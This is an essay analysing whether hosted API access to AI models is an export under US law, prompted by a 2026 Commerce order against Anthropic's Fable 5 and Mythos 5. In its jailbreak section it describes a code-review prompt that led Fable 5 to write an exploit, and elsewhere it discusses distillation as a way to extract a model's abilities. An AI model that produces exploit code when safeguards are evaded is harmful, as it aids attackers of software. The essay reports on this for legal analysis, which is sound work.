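# Is access to a hosted AI model an export? What a court ruling either way would leave to the President and to Congress

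## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Export controls are laws under which a company needs a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. In the United States the Commerce Department administers them for items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. On June 12, 2026 Commerce applied them to something new: two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. Customers never receive a copy of these models. They have API access, meaning that they send a prompt over the internet and get back an answer while the model stays on the provider's servers. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another. Chat applications work in much the same way, and the term covers them too.)

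The order was based on the assumption that a company exports something when it answers such a prompt from someone abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the question unsettled, and it remains so because Commerce withdrew the order after eighteen days and no court ruled on it.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with guardrails that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The company had at first thought models of this class too dangerous to release because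 they were so good at finding weaknesses in software, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, wording prompts so that the model did something its safeguards should have stopped. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a nearly hour-by-hour timeline. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The letter from Commerce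 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in a Bloomberg story reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no basis for the restriction, and left it in force "until further notice".

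The order's text allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address, for example, would not distinguish a Canadian engineer in Texas from an American colleague. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom worked on the models.

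Talks began almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff were at Commerce by June 15. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to lift the restriction. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, and on June 23 a customer sued.

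On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the restriction, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time". Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, but the government could name every organization that would use it, which nobody could do for a public chatbot.

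Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing his department's new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks." Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an added safeguard. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to relent.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

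David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls reluctantly after Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays this account. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful model's full cyber abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed the warning. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

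Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. It distinguished universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which get a particular answer in particular circumstances. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it doubted that any developer could rule out narrow ones. It wrote that the technique in question essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a handful of minor, already known vulnerabilities.

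Anthropic's longer account of June 30, written after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, contains more claims that can be checked. It discloses that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement left out. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one. The company nonetheless trained a new classifier (a separate AI system that screens requests and answers), which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

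An interested party ran these tests. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, offers some outside support, though Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

The government has offered less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce office responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, old and new, and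 agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still have a worrying gap. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China had gained access to Mythos. If those fears contributed to the order, the Amazon report was only part of the reason for it.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this one technique. That evidence does not show whether officials knew of something worse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access when asked, which suggests that the company's conduct mattered at least as much as the model's abilities.

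### The terms of export control, applied to a hosted model

Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Most of the system relies on a catalog called the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, which an exporter looks up to learn which destinations need a license.

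In June 2026 the list had no working entry for AI models. The Biden administration had written one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covering model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes that phrase in discussing the June 2026 order.

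The EAR define an export in two main ways, both in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. The first is sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". The second is releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

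"Foreign person" includes tourists, students and employees on work visas, as well as organizations formed under foreign law. The individuals it excludes, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, are US citizens, green card holders, and protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum.

The next question is what counts as a release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa opens the files that hold Fable 5's weights at Anthropic's offices. If the weights are controlled technology, that is probably a release, and so a deemed export to India. If she then goes home and asks Fable 5 a question through the public website, she sees an answer but no weights or source code, and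 nothing about how Anthropic built the model except what the answer may give away.

Lutnick's first letter imposed a license requirement on exporting "the Mythos or Fable models", but its central sentence does not mention prompts or answers. In his second letter, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he found safeguards sufficient "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 and therefore dropped the license requirement for exporting the model to them. The second letter thus treated letting someone use the model as exporting it. This is the access theory, the claim that allowing a foreign person to query a hosted model is itself an export or release of that model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a novel position for BIS.

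### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce could impose all this in an afternoon because it used an is-informed letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for a stated kind of transaction. The name comes from several regulations that require a license once BIS has "informed" the exporter of a risk. The clause Lutnick used, which concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, lets BIS inform exporters by publishing a notice or "individually by specific notice". The license requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS need not warn the company first, hear its side, or show it the evidence.

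The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off and that this one had gone through no interagency review. The company can apply for a license after receiving the letter. But BIS reviews applications under the clause in Lutnick's letter with a presumption of denial, so in practice the letter was much closer to a ban than the word "license" implies.

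The Commerce Department had used such letters before, mostly for chips. On August 26, 2022, the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 processors to China or Russia, as Mayer Brown (2022) recounts. A year later, BIS published new limits on advanced chips that were to begin on November 17, 2023, after a 30-day wait. It then told Nvidia that the limits applied at once to several of its products, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls Effective Immediately* (2023). The letter imposed the same requirement as the rule but removed the wait for one company.

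Thirty days is fast compared with the ordinary route. In 2018 Congress told Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need new controls and to take public comment on its choices. Commerce asked for comments on emerging technologies in January 2019 and on foundational ones in August 2020. It had still taken no further action when a congressional commission criticized it for failing to carry out the law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

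ECRA exempts most of what BIS does from the general federal requirements on rulemaking and hearings, according to Civic Source's text of *50 U.S.C. § 4821*. BIS is therefore usually free of those requirements even when it does not act by letter. In FindLaw's text, the section on emerging technologies requires public comment but also permits interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". Among their twelve questions to Lutnick, the House members asked whether that wording excuses Commerce from the comment period that the same section requires.

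When Commerce sends a letter instead of issuing a rule, companies mainly lose a public text in which every developer can see where the threshold lies. After June 12, the closest thing to a threshold was an administration official's remark to Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler did little to dispel that impression in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the government's voluntary program for reviewing new models before release. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners whose names it shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, with no known letter. It is unclear how much OpenAI acted out of fear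 of a letter, because the voluntary program was also pushing it in that direction.

The Anthropic letter, though, was unprecedented in its reach. The earlier chip letters concerned physical products and particular destinations. This one covered every foreign person in every country, including allies, and restricted something that had been free of export controls the day before.

### Weights, outputs and access

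*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce could have meant to control in June: the model's weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. The legal case differs for each.

A control on weights fits export law most easily. Weights are files that a person can copy, carry abroad or show to a colleague. Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign staff but not ordinary users of Fable 5. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

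Under the output theory, export controls would apply to particular answers. The EAR define "technology" broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and they already cover some software for conducting cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and sending it to a reader in another country would plainly be an export. This theory stretches the word "release" much less, because the user actually receives the controlled information. It would also apply to few answers, since most have nothing to do with any controlled item. A provider could in principle comply by blocking the few that do, which was the purpose of Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.

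The dispute over the jailbreak matters legally. If the classifiers work, concern about dangerous answers doesn't justify cutting off all foreign users. If they fail, Commerce can argue that it had to stop all foreign use because nobody could reliably block just the dangerous part. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend its order on this preventive ground unless remote use of a model is itself an export.

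Under the access theory, access to a hosted model is itself an export, so the theory does not depend on the preventive argument. The content of the exchange does not matter under this theory. A Canadian who asks Fable 5 to translate a menu would need a license, as would a foreign intelligence officer who asks it for a working exploit.

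## The case that Commerce already has the power

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited two provisions of export law without explaining how either applied to a model that customers use over the internet. The government's argument therefore has to come mostly from the text of the law and from lawyers who have tried to make it. Loveless, an export attorney, finds the argument persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless writes that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. In Loveless's view, if officials thought a jailbreak would give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

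Loveless assumes that there was an export to stop. A fuller version of the argument has to show that export law covers models, that a foreign person's use of a model counts as an export (the hardest step), and that Commerce may impose a license requirement by letter.

### A model as an "item"

ECRA applies to "items". The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", and technology includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The files that make up Fable 5 fit this definition easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden-era rule, had already treated part of a model this way by putting the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list.

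BIS formally deleted that list entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the deletion doesn't weaken the government's case much. As Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), an American product remains subject to the EAR even when no entry covers it, and BIS can still restrict it because of who will use it or for what. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a foreign company that plans to transfer an American model. If BIS believed the transfer could help someone develop a missile, it could inform the company that the transfer needed a license, even if the model ordinarily needed none.

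According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before June treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the firm notes that the word has been there since at least 1996. The distinction matters because an ordinary user never receives the weights. If the controlled item is instead the whole working system, Commerce has more room to argue that the user receives part of it.

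### The access theory

The wording of ECRA's definition of "export" helps the government's case. The definition "includes" the transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner" and the "release or transfer" of related technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A list that begins with "includes" normally gives examples, so Commerce can argue that Congress left room for kinds of export that nobody had in mind in 2018. Congress also added "transfer", which is broader than "release", a term BIS has defined narrowly.

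On this reading, a foreign customer who uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software has received what matters about the model. An intelligence officer with an account can use it for much the same purposes as one who stole the weights, and he doesn't need to find the chips to run it. In ECRA's statement of policy, Congress wrote of controlling "the release of items for use in" the spread of weapons, which suggests that it cared about what people can do with an item as well as where the item goes. Cremean adds that policymakers, with emerging technology and China in mind, deliberately drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

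It is hard to identify what is exported when someone uses a hosted model. The statute refers to transmitting "the item" and transferring "technology or source code", but when a customer in Toronto queries Fable 5, the customer receives text and the model stays where it was. Commerce can use the word "includes" to add new kinds of export, but it would still need to explain what Anthropic had sent, and BIS's own past guidance on cloud services weighs against treating access as an export. Tech Policy Press also considers this problem new. Officials have long controlled intangible code, it says, but under rules written for separate transfers of an identifiable thing, while a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time.

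The EAR's definition of release includes a paragraph on access. Anyone who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, needs the same authorization as for an export. Giving a foreign person the password to a folder of controlled blueprints can therefore require a license. Commerce could compare an account on a hosted model to that password. But the paragraph applies only where the password leads to a release, and the password to Fable 5 gives the user a text box, not the model's files.

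Lawyers disagree even about whether Lutnick adopted the access theory in his first letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter used the EAR's own terms for the acts that needed a license: sending or taking the models out of the country, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. Mayer Brown takes this to mean that API access is a release. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". He has a point about the wording, but Lutnick's second letter gave named partners access by lifting the license requirement, which leaves little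 doubt that Commerce understood the first letter to restrict access.

### Distillation

Commerce's best answer to the question of what leaves the country is distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities. The copier sends the model a very large number of prompts, stores the answers, and uses them to train a second model, adjusting its weights until its answers come close to the original's. The copier never sees the original weights but ends up with a new set that can do some of the same things. Developers do this openly with their own models, often to make a smaller version, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, to mean the large-scale extraction of abilities from American systems, through unauthorized access, to build models for a foreign adversary.

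If enough answers let a rival rebuild part of a model, Commerce can argue that together they "reveal" the technology inside it, which is the EAR's test for a release. Anthropic would have trouble denying the danger because, as Harvard Law Review points out, it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by systematic querying. Copying could also save a rival a lot of money. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. IAPS acknowledges some disagreement about how well the method works. Training on another model's answers does not always improve the model being trained, and it may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

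Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, a translated version that people can barely read. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, although a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers one.

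The comparison helps Anthropic when the user is a foreign student in Boston, but less when the user is abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends object code overseas is exporting software, whatever the recipient can learn from it. Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic sent some part of the model by sending answers.

A more serious weakness is that copying a model by distillation takes a large number of queries, so the argument does not explain why a single question should need a license. It could support a license requirement for customers who send suspicious volumes of prompts, or a cap on the number of answers a foreign account may collect. A jailbreak reportedly triggered the June order, and that is a different problem because a jailbreak can yield one dangerous answer without giving anyone a copy of the model.

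In November, BIS addressed the remote use of chips without needing the access theory. Morrison Foerster describes a rule that requires a license for the chips themselves when the exporter knows they will go into a data center supplying large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Because the chips are physical goods, BIS could regulate their shipment and leave open whether their later use over the internet was an export.

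### The output theory

Because the user does receive the answer, the output theory requires only that some answers count as technology. An article on AI outputs in Just Security says some clearly do under existing law. The definition of technology depends on what the information can be used for, not on whether a human engineer or a model produced it. The State Department's separate rules for weapons define "technical data" in the same way.

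Suppose a user in another country sends Fable 5 two prompts. In the first, he asks for a way to break into a common type of server. The classifier misses the request, and the model answers with working exploit code and notes on how to run it. In the second, he asks for a summary of *Middlemarch*. To decide whether the exploit needed a license, Commerce would ask whether the EAR control software or equipment for attacks of this kind, whether the answer contains information necessary to develop or use it, and whether the control applies to the user's country. If the answer to all three is yes, Anthropic has exported controlled technology, just as if an employee had emailed the same material. The summary came from the same weights through the same account, but it doesn't help anyone develop, produce or use an item, so it isn't technology and needs no license, whereas under the access theory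 both answers would need one.

Commerce could try to widen the theory. ECRA's definition of technology does not require the item to be on a list, and one of the provisions Lutnick cited applies to "any item subject to the EAR". Instructions for building an ordinary payroll program, for example, are information necessary to develop software. So Commerce might argue that most coding help is unlisted technology, which BIS may restrict when it fears the wrong person will get it. That would cover far more than exploits, though still not the summary of *Middlemarch*, and the EAR's exception for widely disseminated software would exclude some of the coding help.

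Even this wider version would not by itself justify a ban on all access, since a license requirement for some answers leaves Anthropic free to send the others. For that, Commerce also has to make the preventive argument that Rozenshtein describes, that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Harvard Law Review raises the difficulty that the dangerous answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS has said merely potential access to technology is not a release.

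The output theory also fits the June letter poorly. Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not mention any category of answer. Mayer Brown notes that he never identified an item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm allows that BIS may have been concerned with the models' offensive outputs and not claiming authority over AI models in general. That legal claim would be narrower, but the order went much further than it could justify.

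### Interim controls on emerging technology

If use of a hosted model is an export, Commerce still needs authority to require a license for it. Lutnick relied partly on ECRA's section on emerging and foundational technologies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, subsection (b)(1), the Secretary must establish appropriate controls on such technologies, including through "interim controls", "such as by informing a person that a license is ...". That wording closely describes an is-informed letter. Congress did not limit the section to physical goods. The controls must cover at least the countries under an American embargo, and the Secretary may extend them to others.

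But the power extends only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a process for identifying it. The President leads that process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also allow a period for public comment. Commerce has not pointed to any such process for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days. House members raised this objection in the letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They cited the wrong paragraph for the comment requirement, but ECRA does contain it. ECRA's exemption from the general law on rulemaking does not remove the requirement, because it comes from ECRA itself.

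The best reply is that agencies identify technologies, not individual products. Commerce opened a public comment round on emerging technologies on November 19, 2018, and artificial intelligence was among the candidates (MassPoint PLLC 2018). Cremean writes that the government flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology but was slow to put specific controls on the list. On this view, the public could already comment on AI years ago, and Lutnick merely applied a control to one example of it. The word "interim" also supports Commerce's case. Congress presumably offered the letter as an example because it expected that Commerce would sometimes need a control before it could finish writing a rule.

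This argument is respectable but has a gap. In 2018 Commerce asked which technologies it should identify, which did not itself identify them. The most natural reading is that an interim control covers the time between identification and a final regulation, so it would be odd if Commerce could use one to skip identification.

Lutnick also accepted a restriction by invoking Section 4817. Harvard Law Review observes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions, protects "informational materials" and that the EAR have no such limit. But Section 4817 bars the Secretary from using its power on technology that the sanctions law exempts. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, as the customer who sued on June 23 argued, the Secretary cannot use Section 4817 to control them.

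Commerce might therefore prefer to rely on the rest of ECRA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly cites section 4812 as general authority to regulate exports, and section 4817 ends with a clause preserving the President's powers under "any other provision of law relating to the control of exports". A court could read "other" to mean only other statutes, which would leave the rest of ECRA outside the clause. But the general authority in section 4812 does not depend on that clause, and BIS's regulations on dangerous users are based on it.

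### The military-intelligence clause

Lutnick's other authority was one of those regulations, and it requires no identification process. Paragraph (b) of *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (a) covers exporters who know that an item is going to such a user, while paragraph (b) requires only that BIS find a risk.

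The obvious objection is that the order applied not just to users like Russian military intelligence but to everyone else, including hospitals in Toronto. The House members asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding. Harvard Law Review thought the choice of provision odd and noted that he had not said which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

Commerce can answer by citing the risk of diversion, in which an item ends up with someone other than the apparent customer. Intelligence officers can hide who they are by working through a front company in a friendly country or using a stolen login, and the regulation covers the named countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located". If Anthropic cannot distinguish Canadian users from Russian ones, a control that applies only to Russians will not keep many of them out. Lutnick's second letter fits this explanation. Commerce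 had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios, and Lutnick then exempted organizations that he could name. Mayer Brown, though skeptical about much else, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record.

This reply justifies a control somewhat wider than the list of countries. But a license requirement for every transaction with every foreigner is hard to reconcile with "specific exports", because it specifies only the product. Mayer Brown calls a requirement that broad on these grounds "without precedent". The reply also does not justify covering Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

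BIS's definitions narrow the clause further. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, and civilian spy agencies come under a different section. Fears that a Chinese company or civilian ministry had gained access to Mythos would not be enough unless U.S. officials also thought the Chinese military's intelligence services would benefit. Because the Chinese government can demand a great deal of companies, U.S. officials might well think this, but Lutnick did not say it.

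Both provisions let Commerce require a license for exports, but neither makes the use of a hosted model an export. Even overwhelming evidence that Russian military intelligence was using Fable 5 would not make that use an export.

### Kessler's testimony

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 for more enforcement money. His prepared statement did not mention Anthropic, but members brought up the company. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report.

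Kessler attributed the order to an evaluation of risk, as the military-intelligence clause calls for. In S&P Global's account, though, he did not connect the risk to any country's military intelligence. He spoke of "the dissemination of the model", which assumes the access theory, since Anthropic had not given copies of the model to the public.

Kessler's reason for holding no interagency review was that an is-informed letter does not require one. That is a good answer under the military-intelligence clause, which mentions only BIS. But it weakens Lutnick's other authority, section 4817, under which several agencies are supposed to identify the technology and the Secretary sets the level of control "in coordination with" other departments.

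Kessler made his remark about the "tools" BIS can use when replying to Ami Bera, a California Democrat who doubted that the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. The June executive order only invites developers to share new models, up to 30 days before release. Kessler is probably right about how companies will behave, but his remark is awkward for the government as a statement of law, because a company does not create a diversion risk by declining to join a voluntary program. The remark gives some support to an objection Phillips-Robins had already made in June, that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

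Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether public, industry-wide rules would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen." BIS issued a rule four months later, but it was about chips.

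## The case that hosted access is a service outside the law

Critics of the June order argue that a customer of Fable 5 buys the use of a program without receiving the program itself, much as a farmer who sends soil to a foreign laboratory gets back results but none of the laboratory's equipment. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Phillips-Robins (2026) writes in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, "There's no 'export' here to restrict."

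Trade lawyers can cite BIS's own answers in support of this view. Three times between 2009 and 2014, BIS answered questions about cloud services, meaning programs and computing power that a provider runs for customers over the internet. Each answer favored the provider.

### The three cloud opinions

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the EAR apply to a stated set of facts. In October 2008 an unnamed company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. Customers would store data or run programs on the company's machines, and the company would not see what they ran. BIS replied in January 2009 that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

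The company had also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service fell outside the regulations. Seventeen years later, Lutnick's order depended on that information. BIS also warned in 2009 that the Treasury's separate sanctions rules might require a license to serve certain places or people, so providers had some reason to screen their customers, but they had no export-control reason to check the nationality of a customer in the United States.

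The 2009 opinion has conditions. A provider that sends the user controlled software or non-public manuals is exporting in the ordinary way. A separate section of the EAR restricts services by Americans who know that their work will directly help someone build missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. Critics can use this second condition too, because it means BIS already had a rule for dangerous services and did not need to call them exports.

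The 2011 opinion is the weakest of the three. BIS reasoned that a provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so could not be making a deemed export by letting its foreign network administrators see controlled technology that customers had stored. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) pointed out within weeks that a person who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if he exports nothing in the usual sense. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) also found the conclusion hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export, and noted that it seemed to leave the customer responsible. The opinion gives Anthropic little help in any case, because it concerns technology that customers upload, whereas Anthropic's foreign researchers work on the company's own model.

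The 2009 opinion leaves a gap because it concerned customers who brought their own programs, while Anthropic's customers use Anthropic's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed that gap in 2014, when someone asked about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all of an application's features on the provider's server and never download it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner using Photoshop on an American server, who works just as he would with a copy on his own hard drive. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) nevertheless concludes that there is "no export of software". The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back.

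The same person asked about foreign governments. BIS ordinarily requires a license to send certain encryption software to government users outside a group of favored countries. It found "no basis for a license requirement" if those governments used the software on a server in the United States. So a foreign ministry could use a program on the Commerce Control List without a license, as long as nobody sent the ministry a copy, and Fable 5 was not even on that list.

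BIS reached this answer although the EAR define "export" more broadly for encryption software than for most things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines exporting such software to include making it available for transfer to people abroad over the internet without adequate precautions. BIS evidently knew how to write a rule about availability when it wanted one, and even that rule concerns software that someone could download.

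Companies across the industry relied on all three opinions, according to Mayer Brown. DeButts (2014), writing the month after the last one, thought it completed the guidance on how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorization. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits that opinion with letting software as a service (selling the use of a program instead of a copy) grow quickly without providers having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export, though that is a large effect to attribute to a two-page letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three opinions in August 2026, two months after the order.

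The 2014 opinion also contains a sentence that helps the government. BIS wrote that although no software left the country, "there may be export of technology in this context", which is broad enough to easily include the output theory. National Law Review warned providers about that sentence at the time.

Critics could try to answer the output theory with another part of the 2009 opinion. BIS said that when a foreign customer downloads data produced on the provider's machines, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the primary benefit. On that reasoning, if a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 for an exploit, the user is the exporter, not Anthropic. The argument is weak because the 2009 customers ran programs that the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic's own model writes the exploit and its classifiers screen the request.

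### What a release has to reveal

When a foreign student in Boston uses Fable 5, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code to her. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that an inspection is not always a release, because someone who sees a machine briefly has not necessarily learned how to build one. It adds that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing by definition. Three commenters worried that the text did not make this explicit enough, and BIS replied that its intent was clear.

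When two other commenters asked about services, BIS answered that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from the weapons-related work already described and the servicing of items involved in a violation. But it also said that the EAR cover exports of software and technology whether or not they happen in connection with a service. So even if API access is a service, Commerce can still win if it identifies some item within the service that reached the customer.

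The critics' best reason to think that hosted access cannot be a deemed export is Harvard Law Review's comparison with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Suppose a company in Boston gives a program in object code to a Brazilian student there, and he installs it on his laptop. He now has the whole program and can run it as often as he likes. With the right tools and enough patience, he can also work backward to something like the source code. The company has still made no deemed export to Brazil, because the EAR's definition covers technology and source code "but not object code".

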